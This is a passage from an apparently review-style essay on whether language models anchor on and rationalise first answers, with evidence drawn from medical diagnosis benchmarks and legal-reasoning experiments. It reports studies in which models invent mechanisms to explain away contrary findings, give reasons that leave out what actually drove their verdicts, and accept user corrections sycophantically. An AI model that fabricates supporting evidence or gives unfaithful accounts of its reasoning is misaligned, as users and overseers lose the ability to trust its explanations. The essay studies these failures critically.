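- **Anchoring bias:** the model fixes on one explanation too early and neglects the alternatives.
- **Fabricated evidence:** the model cites an alarm or measurement that isn't in the data.

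Here "anchoring bias" is closer to what doctors call premature closure, which means settling on a conclusion before having enough information. A model can do this before it encounters any contrary evidence. Only a failure to update describes a model defending its answer, and a model can fail to update without inventing a claim.

Riddell and colleagues compared the accuracy of attempts with and without each failure. They used the relative risk of being correct, the kind of ratio that Chakrabarti used for false claims, and the risk difference:

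risk difference = P(correct | failure present) − P(correct | failure absent)

Failure to update, anchoring bias, stalled or repetitive reasoning, and arbitrary selection of evidence were each associated with a drop in accuracy of at least 15 percentage points and a relative risk below 0.55. For example, if a model were right in 40% of attempts without a certain failure and 20% with it, the risk difference would be −20 percentage points and the relative risk would be 0.5.

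Fabricated evidence was not among the strongest predictors, but the scoring may have hidden its effect. An attempt counted as correct if any of its three proposals was right, and as containing fabrication if any cited invented evidence. A model could therefore give the right cause first and then invent support for the other two required proposals.

Models also differed in which failures they made. When they could use tools, the Qwen 3 models had high rates of failures in the group that includes not updating, but low rates in the group that includes anchoring bias. Command R+ had the opposite pattern. This suggests a remedy for one problem might do little for the other. For example, a prompt to list several possible causes could reduce premature closure, but it would not make a model revise its conclusion when a tool's output contradicts it.

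These are only correlations. A difficult fault could make a model more likely both to fixate on one explanation and to be wrong. The models also did poorly overall. Even with three proposals allowed, the best result for naming both the location and type of fault was 36% on the easier of two systems and about 9% on the harder one. Two authors checked the labels for 30 attempts and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but that agreement doesn't establish what caused the wrong diagnoses.

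### Explanations after the truth is known

In the studies above, the model had to recognise the error for itself, but in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the researcher told the models the correct answer in 603 sessions before asking them to explain their choices. Their task was to match three handwritten answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" with the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, while the oldest wrote about hockey tickets.

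The models almost never blamed the text or the task for their mistakes. A search for such excuses found them in 4 of the 603 explanations, 3 of them from DeepSeek V4, which also opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. The search used fixed word patterns, so it may have missed subtler excuses. Some of the 603 sessions also had no mistake to excuse. For example, Claude Fable 5 matched all three answers correctly in 33 of 36 sessions when it had no information about where the texts came from.

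These explanations show that models readily accept a correction when a user presents it as fact, but not that the models recognised why the correction was right. The researcher never revealed false ages for comparison, and a model that agreed with whatever the user said could have written much the same explanations.

DeepSeek V4's frequent mentions of stereotyping, described earlier, fit its choices. In the trials without background information, it attributed the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults 38 times out of 42. But anyone who saw its guesses beside the true ages could give the same explanation. GPT-4o was wrong about as often but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations, so the two models may differ mostly in how they write about mistakes.

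The researcher also tested whether a warning helped, by telling the models before some trials that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might when writing for a teacher. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4, the model that most often named the bias afterwards, showed no sign of avoiding it when warned. Its accuracy went from 23% to 18%, a difference that could easily be chance.

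The paper suggests retesting models in the same conversation, with the three answers in a new order. A model could pass that test by repeating the ages it had just read. A new set of answers from other writers would better test whether explaining a mistake helps a model avoid the next one.

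## Medical diagnosis: whether contrary findings change the answer

Medicine is a good test of revision because one finding can decide between two diseases that otherwise look alike. The cough case depended on such a finding, but it was a single vignette. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair are nearly identical, but a few altered findings change the correct diagnosis. The name refers to the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar pattern can stop people from seeing a better answer.

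### One changed line in the history

One pair describes a 22-year-old man who smokes. He has sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in, along with shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. Everything else stays the same. The model in the paper's example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

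The researchers started from DDXPlus, a large set of computer-generated patient records. They kept only records in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5%, then used a language model to swap the deciding findings. Three models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each pair, and at least two had to agree that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians also reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid.

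In a stricter check, the physicians would have diagnosed the trap cases themselves, because approving a proposed diagnosis is easier than choosing it over a close rival. A pneumothorax is still quite plausible in a young smoker with this pain and family history, and a doctor would probably order a scan before deciding. Some of the errors on trap cases may therefore be reasonable second choices.

### What the bias trap rate counts

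The main measure covers only pairs in which the model got the control case right:

bias trap rate = trap cases given the control's diagnosis / control cases diagnosed correctly

GPT-5 correctly diagnosed about 2,923 of the control cases (54.30%). In about 1,516 of these pairs, it gave the same diagnosis for the paired trap case, so its bias trap rate was 51.87%. It diagnosed the trap case correctly in about 849 of these pairs and gave a third diagnosis in the remaining 558 or so.

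The table shows the same breakdown for six of the 17 systems tested. The last three columns divide the pairs in which the model solved the control case. The first and third of those columns are derived from other numbers in the paper. All values are percentages.

| Model | Control cases solved | Trap case also solved | Same diagnosis as control (bias trap rate) | Some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
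| GPT-5 | 54.30 | 29.1 | 51.87 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58 | 20.5 | 60.90 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09 | 29.4 | 42.98 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.20 | 26.8 | 46.12 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.25 | 29.5 | 43.46 | 27.1 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.03 | 15.9 | 66.10 | 18.0 |

These are 2025 models, and their successors may do better. Baichuan-M2-32B, which had the highest trap rate of all, is a specialised medical model.

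Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to these traps because they have learned the usual patterns too well. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two were equally likely to solve the trap case after solving the control. Claude's trap rate was lower because it more often gave a third diagnosis that was also wrong. A model can therefore have a low trap rate because it is less consistent, even if it is no better at using the changed finding.

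The trap rate also doesn't measure revision directly. The model reads each case separately and sees all the findings at once, so the text contains no earlier answer for it to keep. If it has a first answer at all, the familiar parts of the case suggest it before the model has considered the rest. Whether the model defends that answer depends on what it does with the changed finding.

### Missing a finding and explaining it away

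The researchers had GPT-5 sort the errors of three reasoning models, itself included, by how the written reasoning treated the deciding finding. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. There were three categories:

- **Blindness:** the reasoning never mentions the finding.
- **Underthinking:** the reasoning mentions the finding but doesn't test the diagnosis against it.
- **Overthinking:** the reasoning invents a mechanism that makes the finding fit the wrong diagnosis.

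Of the three categories, only overthinking is rationalisation. It involves an invented mechanism, so it also meets the four-part test for defending a first answer, if the familiar pattern counts as that answer. The other two are failures to notice or use evidence, which would count as ordinary errors on the sceptical view.

The paper attributes just over 35% of GPT-5's errors to blindness, meaning that GPT-5 never mentioned the contrary finding. It also reports 43% for underthinking and 22% for overthinking, in which GPT-5 explained the finding away. The wording implies that these two figures are shares of only the errors in which GPT-5 mentioned the finding. But all three figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that each is a share of all errors. The appendix doesn't settle the question because it repeats the categories without the percentages. On either reading, GPT-5 explained the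 finding away in less than a quarter of its errors. The share is 22% if the figure covers all errors, and about 14% if it covers only those in which GPT-5 mentioned the finding.

The paper attributes the chest-pain error to a familiar pattern of a young man, sudden pain and a family history of pneumothorax. This pattern fits either of the first two categories. To explain the clot away, a model would have to add something like this invented sentence: "The blood thinners he took for his clot weakened the lining of his lung, which made a collapse more likely." A reader without medical training could easily mistake that for a good use of the evidence.

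The blindness category is based on what the model wrote, and a chain of thought can leave out things that affected the answer. But here the answer usually stayed the same as in the control case, so the simplest explanation is that the omitted finding had little influence.

### An audit for evidence that should be there

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called ECR-Agent, which takes a model through a fixed series of steps. The model first suggests up to five diagnoses and separately lists the patient's findings as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical sources for findings that would separate the candidates. For each candidate, it asks what the patient should have if that diagnosis were true, and rereads the case to look for anything missing. Each diagnosis d receives a score:

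S(d) = w₁ × matching findings − w₂ × conflicting findings − w₃ × expected findings that are missing

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of evidence counts. The last term is meant to counter rationalisation by deducting points from a diagnosis for missing evidence, however well the model can explain the findings that are present. In a final audit, the model considers the scores together with its first impression and similar past cases.

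In the chest-pain case, the audit lists four matches for embolism. For pneumothorax, it lists two matches, one missing finding (a scan showing a collapsed lung) and one finding that supposedly rules it out (the earlier clot). If every weight is 1 and the clot counts as a conflict, embolism scores 4 and pneumothorax 0. The agent changed its diagnosis to embolism, which was correct.

Some of these entries are wrong, however. One match listed for pneumothorax is a personal history of the condition, but the patient in the trap case has no such history. An earlier clot makes an embolism more likely but cannot rule out a collapsed lung. The audit also counts the lack of a scan against pneumothorax but not against embolism, though both take a scan to confirm. So the agent reached the right answer partly through an unsupported rule that the audit should have caught.

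With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, the agent lowered the bias trap rate from 43.46% to 33.75%. That result is for the whole system, including a memory built from 853 training cases with GPT-5 correcting the mistakes. Without the memory, the rate was 38.32%. The paper doesn't test the penalty for missing findings on its own.

The agent also solved far more control cases (69.49%, up from 40.25%), and the share of pairs in which it solved both cases doubled from 11.86% to 24.21%. Most of that increase came from better diagnosis in general. When the agent solved the control case, it also solved the paired trap case 34.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% for Qwen3-32B alone. MDAgents, an existing system in which several copies of a model discuss a case, also reached 34.8% with the same model, although it solved only 29.70% of the control cases. The audit may make a model somewhat more responsive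 to contrary findings, but that improvement is smaller than the headline gains.

### When findings arrive one at a time

Doctors and nurses usually hear a patient's main complaint and form an impression before they learn the rest of the case, so a first answer can become fixed early. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested language models for this problem in triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently an emergency patient needs care. Six models read 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, and 50 more that clinicians had written. The models rated the urgency from 1 (highest) to 5 at five points in each conversation, the first after four turns, which covered the main complaint, and the last at the end.

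The researchers compared the ratings with the correct ones using quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Given a complete written record, the models scored between 0.592 and 0.701. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and their scores after the full conversation were not significantly better than after the first four turns.

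Deleting later turns made almost no difference to the scores, while deleting the opening complaint changed them by 0.02 to 0.21. The paper describes this as anchoring on the complaint, but the complaint seems to matter because of what it contains, wherever it appears. When the researchers moved it to the end of the conversation, the final scores returned to their usual level. If the models had fixed on whatever they read first, the complaint should have had less influence at the end.

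The later turns did have some effect. In the four open-weight models, the researchers tracked the surprisal of the correct rating:

surprisal = −ln P(correct rating | conversation so far)

Between the first and last points in the conversation, the negative log probability of the correct rating rose by 0.74 to 1.82 on average, meaning that the probability itself fell to between about a half and a sixth of its initial value. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to pick out warning signs from the later turns, both found more in urgent cases than in mild ones. The models could recognise relevant evidence but didn't use it to improve their ratings. One possible reason is that they gave most patients a rating of 2 or 3 and may have become surer of those middle ratings as the conversation went on.

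In a separate test on 50 of the simulated conversations, models and three expert clinicians could decide when to commit to a rating. The clinicians generally waited longer and scored between 0.887 and 0.943, while the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. Part of the gap comes from the models stopping early. The gap doesn't show models defending an error, because they gave ratings without making false claims to support them, and in the main experiment each rating was a fresh judgment of the conversation so far.

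### Finding one condition and missing another

A patient can also have more than one condition, so a first diagnosis can be right but incomplete. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six models interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions each, asking up to 20 questions per interview. None of the models named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of the interviews.

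To find out why, the researchers created patients with two equally severe conditions and ran each interview twice, starting with findings from a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other one. Because the same patients appeared in both versions, the order of the findings must have caused this difference. This is better evidence of anchoring than the triage study provides.

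The patient's opening symptoms influenced the diagnosis less when they also pointed to the second condition. In another experiment, the patient first mentioned a symptom of condition A, then either two more symptoms specific to A or two that A and B share. With the shared symptoms, GPT-5.6 identified B 51% of the time, up from 37%, and identified A about as often as before. Still, it named both conditions only 32% of the time, up from 27%.

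Stopping too early explains only part of the problem. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. In the cases drawn from DDXPlus, it named exactly the right set of diagnoses for only 10% of patients with two conditions, even when given the full record. The records contained enough information to do better, since a simple statistical model could recover at least 79% of the sets from them.

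Kesmen and colleagues describe this as tracking a single hypothesis. It falls outside the four-part test because the diagnosis the model keeps is correct. The model fails to add a second diagnosis, and it can make this error without inventing anything.

### Ending the search too soon

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), 32 models worked through 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds and had to request each test result or piece of history individually. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first and second rounds but only 26% in the third, which contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were generally more accurate (a correlation of 0.69).

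The paper also reports strong anchoring. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the third round. This figure is easy to misread because it includes partly correct answers, which were twice as common in the first round as completely wrong ones. The third round also required much more detail. In one case, the correct first diagnosis was myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disorder, and the correct final diagnosis was a specific high-risk form of acute myeloid leukaemia. Models correctly changed from the first disease to the second but lost marks for omitting details such as the risk group. The paper counts this as deterioration, although these models had revised their diagnosis in response to new evidence.

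The models also varied greatly in how often they corrected initial diagnoses that were not fully right. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its own, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the written reasoning of 17 models and found errors in 89 of 1,008 responses. The most common were ending the search after one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis too soon, and holding on to a first impression despite contrary information. Only the last of these could be a case of defending a wrong answer, so the study is mainly evidence that models stop looking too early. Invented findings were rare, but the reviewer was also a language model and may have missed false claims that a specialist would have noticed.

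Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested more directly whether models commit to an answer when they shouldn't. They removed the correct option from 250 MedQA exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option between 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. On questions that still had a correct option, the prompt had little effect on most models, but Grok 3 answered fewer correctly.

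These percentages may overstate the problem, since exam questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step. With the best option gone, the second best may be a defensible reply. Open-ended health questions avoid this difficulty. When these questions lacked necessary details, the models gave specific guidance too soon in 73% to 96% of cases with no obvious sign of danger, but in only 5% to 36% of urgent cases.

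These results all show models committing to an answer early. The researchers did not give the models contrary evidence after a first answer, so the study can't show whether the models would have defended that answer. The stick-or-switch study showed that a model can commit quickly and still be easily persuaded to change its answer.

### What human reviewers find in the errors

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used two human reviewers to classify mistakes, whereas most of these studies used language models. GPT-5.2 answered 193 questions from a British exam for hospital doctors, three times in its fast mode and three times in its reasoning mode. It was right 94.8% of the time in the fast mode and 97.2% in the reasoning mode, which left 46 wrong answers across both modes. The reviewers did not know which mode had produced each wrong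 answer.

Half of the errors came from misreading the question (12) or choosing a familiar diagnosis over a more probable one (11). Three were cases of premature closure. Only six fell into the two categories closest to defending an answer, confirmation bias (5) and anchoring (1). Repeated attempts at the same question inflate these counts, since the five cases of confirmation bias came from at most two questions.

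The reviewers did not classify any of the 46 as primarily an invented or false medical fact. The explanations may still have contained some, because the reviewers recorded only where each one first went wrong. If GPT-5.2 misread a question and then invented a fact to support its answer, they would have counted only the misreading.

On one question, about how a drug had disturbed a patient's blood salts, the model made the opposite error and abandoned a correct first answer. In two of three attempts, the reasoning mode identified the right mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial" and chose a wrong one.

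An earlier analysis, *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026), is consistent with this. A physician and an informatics researcher examined the 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong and found that 26 (41%) were flawed, because a necessary image was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They classified only one of the 37 real errors as premature closure. In the largest group, with 11 errors, o1 gave the wrong findings too much weight. In a lung cancer case, for example, it focused on the patient's asbestos exposure and gave too little weight to his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking.

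Giving the wrong findings too much weight could be the first step toward defending a wrong answer, but it could equally be a single bad judgment. The flawed questions are another reason for caution, although they make up only about 2% of the full test, too few to explain the high rates of premature closure in the study by Handler and colleagues. When a model gets nearly everything right, a few flawed questions can account for a large share of its apparent mistakes.

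### How medical students respond to an early distraction

People make similar mistakes. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how long students spent on each part of a case, which the model studies did not measure. In the experiment, 58 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed 12 written cases. Some cases contained a striking but misleading detail at the beginning or the end. For instance, a man with liver cirrhosis mentioned that he had once had prostate cancer.

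| Misleading detail | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors linked to the detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

Students read about 11% faster when the misleading detail came first, but not significantly faster when it came last. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, in which students settle on a diagnosis and pay less attention to what they read afterward. They acknowledge that students may instead have read on mainly to confirm their first idea, which would be closer to defending it. The instructions may also have increased the effect, because they told students to work quickly and said that "the first impression is often correct".

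Whether the detail was present mattered more than where it appeared. The difference in accuracy between early and late details was not statistically significant, and both led to about the same number of related errors. The triage models likewise responded to the main complaint whether it came first or last.

The students scored low even without a distraction, which suggests that many of them didn't know the diseases well. Al Essa and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which misleading details did not affect physicians who knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Lack of knowledge explains the triage models' errors less completely, because the models could pick out the warning signs and still misjudge how urgent the case was.

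## Law: whether the verdict depends on the reasons given

A court normally has to give legal reasons for its decision, and legal scholars have long argued over whether those reasons produce the decision. Formalists hold that judges reach the outcome by applying rules and precedents (earlier decisions on the same point) to the facts. Legal realists hold that morality, policy and personal preference also influence judges, and that judges often use legal doctrine to justify a decision they reached on other grounds. Realists therefore suspect that many judicial opinions are post hoc reasoning. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) describes a position in between, that judges pursue their own aims only as far as they can justify the result in legal terms.

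An experiment on 31 US federal judges gives the realists some support. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked the judges to decide an appeal against a war-crimes conviction (described in Posner and Saran, *Judge AI*, 2026). The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, which should not have mattered legally. The precedent favoured either upholding or overturning the conviction. The judges upheld it about 35 percentage points more often when the defendant was contemptuous, while the precedent had no significant effect. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations.

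### Why a wrong verdict is hard to identify

The first condition in the four-part test for defending a first answer is that the answer is wrong, which is often unclear in law. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) uses 110 test cases, each with a court opinion and a dissent, so trained judges had disagreed about the same facts. The right answer also varies with place and time. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that a statute that applied in 2021 may no longer apply because of a court ruling or a change in the law.

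A false claim can be just as hard to identify. Suppose a model decides that prison staff violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment by reading a prisoner's medical letters, and supports this with the invented sentence "Exposing a prisoner's medical history is degrading, and degrading treatment is prohibited." A lawyer might call this sentence a bad argument, a bold one or a misstatement of the law, whereas a doctor can look up whether a patient started enalapril before developing a cough.

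A supporting argument is also weaker evidence of rationalisation in law than elsewhere, because legal writing requires one whatever the verdict. Researchers have therefore mostly tested the narrower question of whether the verdict changes when the law does.

### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the law the question asked about. They illustrate the method with a made-up case in which prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without consent. The model first has to say whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. In a separate run, it has to say whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article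 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds a violation both times, it may have based its verdicts on the facts alone.

The researchers ran seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of task, usually with 30 cases per model. The European cases followed the pattern above. For US Supreme Court opinions (SCOTUS), the "authority" was only a subject area, and the task was to determine whether the opinion was mainly about, for example, criminal procedure or economic activity. For confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI), the task was to determine whether the contract contained a particular obligation. In CaseHOLD, the model received an excerpt from a US decision and chose which of five legal rulings belonged in it. The researchers replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe".

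Depending on the model and task, the reasoning named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. The table shows how often the verdict changed, as ranges across models for the first pair of authorities tested on each task:

| Task | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases whose correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD | 0.0–21.7% | not applicable |
| European human rights cases (ECHR) | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
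| US Supreme Court subject areas (SCOTUS) | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI) | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. That is reasonable, because the prompt told the models to name the authority they relied on, and the question already contained it except in CaseHOLD. But the first column of figures is easy to misread as a failure rate.

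In CaseHOLD, a different case name gives a model no reason to change its choice, because the excerpt still describes the same legal point and only one of the five rulings fits it. The researchers acknowledge that the name may be redundant, so a model that never changed its choice may still have read the excerpt properly.

In the other three tasks, an unchanged verdict can be correct because the facts may violate neither article, or both. Half of the European cases in the main sample involved a violation of the first article, so if none had involved a violation of the second, a perfect model would have changed its verdict half of the time. The correct answers for the contracts differed in 12 of 30 cases, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in 40%. All the models changed theirs more often than that.

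### When the correct answers differ

The second column of figures avoids this problem by including only cases in which exactly one of the two correct answers is yes. A model that gives the same verdict both times must then be wrong once. The models gave the same verdict both times about half of the time or more on the European cases, and a third to half of the time on the contracts. These errors show that the verdict often failed to change with the law in question when it should have.

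A model that guessed would also change its verdict half the time, so many of these errors could come from not knowing how to apply the law. Llama 3 8B, which had the lowest figure on the European cases (21.4%), had answered only 48.1% of the original Article 8 questions correctly. A general tendency to favour yes or no, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found, would lower the figure further.

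A model can also change its verdict when it shouldn't. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 8 of the 12 contracts where the correct answers differed, and on 5 of the 18 where they were the same. On the European cases, rewording the question was enough to change 14% to 23% of verdicts, so some changes that look like responses to the law are due to instability.

The researchers also checked whether the models settled on a verdict before mentioning the law. At the end of each sentence, they read the model's likely verdict from its internal activity, much like the probes described earlier. They defined commitment as the earliest sentence after which this verdict stayed the same. No model committed before it first named the authority. This seems to count against the view that the answer comes first, but the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the first reading came at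 the end of that sentence. The researchers point out that they would have missed a verdict that was already fixed when the model began to write.

A model's verdict can also depend on an authority that the model rarely names. On the Supreme Court task, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict more often than any other model (76.7%), evidently in response to the subject area, but it named that area again after committing in only 10% of cases.

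### Cases in which the verdict follows the law

Two studies of simulated judging found more dependence on the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o 100 times, with 25 runs for each combination of defendant and precedent. The defendant's character had no significant effect, but the precedent did. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported doing so. It still upheld the conviction in about 76% of runs when the precedent supported overturning it, so it "followed precedent" only in the sense that the precedent affected its decisions. Posner and Saran suggest that it may be biased towards upholding lower courts.

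They also checked whether each decision matched its explanation. Three of the 31 judges voted to overturn the conviction after giving reasons to uphold it, whereas GPT-4o never contradicted its reasons in this way. GPT-4o's consistency doesn't show that its reasons led to its decisions, because a rationalisation also matches the decision it defends.

In a more revealing test, they gave GPT-4o the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding the conviction, and told it to follow one of several legal philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time, but its reasons changed with the instruction. When told to be a formalist, it gave legalistic reasons, and when told to be a realist, it gave reasons of policy and morality, writing that its decision "reflects the legal realities of international warfare". This is what one would expect if GPT-4o fitted its reasons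 to the verdict. But the precedent supported that verdict, and a thoughtful realist could have agreed with it, so GPT-4o was not defending an error.

In another variation, GPT-4o played a scholar assessing the trial court's decision. The defendant's character now had a significant effect, though GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned it. The judges' opinions and the models' explanations in the answer-order experiment by Turpin and colleagues had the same kind of omission. The paper reports that GPT-4o agreed more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which is the opposite of how the judges behaved. Either the effect was reversed or the paper describes it incorrectly.

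*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model's verdict can depend on the law. It repeats an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman is badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs her damages. The court has valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap.

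Which law applies depends on where the court sits. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people live. If the accident happened in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, the Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and the South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. If the accident happened in Nebraska and both people live in Kansas, the Wyoming court should apply Nebraska law and the South Dakota court should apply Kansas law.

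In all 200 runs, across every combination of court, accident location and sympathetic party, GPT-5 gave the answer that the experiment treats as correct. The judges gave that answer about 52% of the time. A fixed preference for one state, one party or the accident location could not have produced GPT-5's result, so its verdict must have depended on the choice-of-law rule. This is a stronger test than the authority swap because every version of the case has a designated correct answer. It is also easier, because the materials included the relevant law and a memorandum from each side arguing for one of the two states.

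The judges' departures were not necessarily mistakes. They applied the Kansas cap 31% of the time, compared with 46% in the experiment's answer key. They may have thought it unjust to leave a disfigured victim mostly uncompensated. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's looser standard always requires the law of the shared home state. A researcher who counted every departure as an error, and every argument for it as a rationalisation, would be assuming that the formalists are right.

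### Supplying legal doctrine

If a model uses legal doctrine only to justify a verdict it has already reached, giving it more doctrine should not change the verdict. Engel and colleagues tested this on 13 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of assembly, which is protected by Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They asked seven models to predict whether the Court had found a violation and to write the Court's reasons.

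There were six conditions. The models received the facts alone, the facts with an outline of the Court's four-step analysis, or the facts with material from the Court's own guide to Article 11. This material came as relevant passages, as a structured map of legal concepts and precedents, as both side by side, or as a plan that GPT-5 had assembled from both. The plan listed the questions to answer and the precedents to consider but left the conclusions open. The scores for the quality of the reasons come mostly from language models that compared them with the Court's:

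| Material added to the facts | Outcome matched the Court | Quality of reasons (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0.64 |
| Outline of the four steps | 74.9% | 0.64 |
| Relevant passages | 80.2% | 0.68 |
| Map of concepts and precedents | 87.2% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90.1% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, combined into a plan | 95.6% | 0.78 |

Giving a model only an outline of the steps to write made no significant difference. Giving it detailed doctrine brought both outcomes and reasons closer to the Court's. The paper's preferred measure of reasoning shows a larger gain, from 0.48 to 0.70, but part of that gain looks artificial because the values for the first two conditions are three-quarters of the scores in the table, when by the paper's own formula they should equal those scores.

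With only 13 cases, a few decisions can change the score a lot. GPT-4o went from 10 correct outcomes to all 13 with the combined plan. Its training ended before the Court decided any of these cases, so it could not have memorised the results. But GPT-5, which wrote the plan, was trained on more recent data and might have known some of them. More material also did not always help. When GPT-5 received only the relevant passages, at high reasoning effort, its matches fell from 84.7% to 53.9%.

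The experiment counts against the strongest realist claim, at least for models, because the doctrine they received changed their decisions. There is weaker evidence that the reasons they then wrote had any influence. Higher-scoring reasons accompanied correct outcomes only slightly more often (an AUC of about 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5). The relationship was negative with the passages alone and with the passages and map side by side.

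### Complete reasoning with a weak link to the result

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the reasons. GPT-5.4 analysed recent cases about freedom of expression under Article 10, and three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared its analyses of 22 of them with the Court's. A full analysis covers whether the state interfered with the right and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

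GPT-5.4 nearly always included all four steps, even when the prompt didn't describe them. The students rated the steps between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, depending on the prompt. But the model's predictions were right in only 77% to 82% of cases, and always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%. The prompt that produced the best-rated reasoning was no more accurate than always answering "violation".

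In a case about printed material sent to a prisoner in Turkey, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference is already a violation, so the analysis could have stopped there, but GPT-5.4 continued to the next steps without drawing the conclusion. It had also relied on a lower Turkish court's ruling that the country's Constitutional Court had overturned. The European Court accepted that the interference was lawful, partly because neither side disputed its lawfulness. GPT-5.4 had no access to that information.

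This looks like reasoning that follows the form of legal analysis without controlling the result, but the statistic offered as support is weaker evidence than it seems. Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08). However, there were few wrong predictions to compare, most ratings were near the top of the scale, and the students' exact scores agreed little more than they would by chance, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

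Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, studied the same question by measuring which combinations of phrases in a case influenced the model's judgment. Even when the output looked correct, a significant share of these combinations reflected misleading or irrelevant logic, so a correct verdict given with good reasons can still depend partly on such logic.

### Dice, false references and old law

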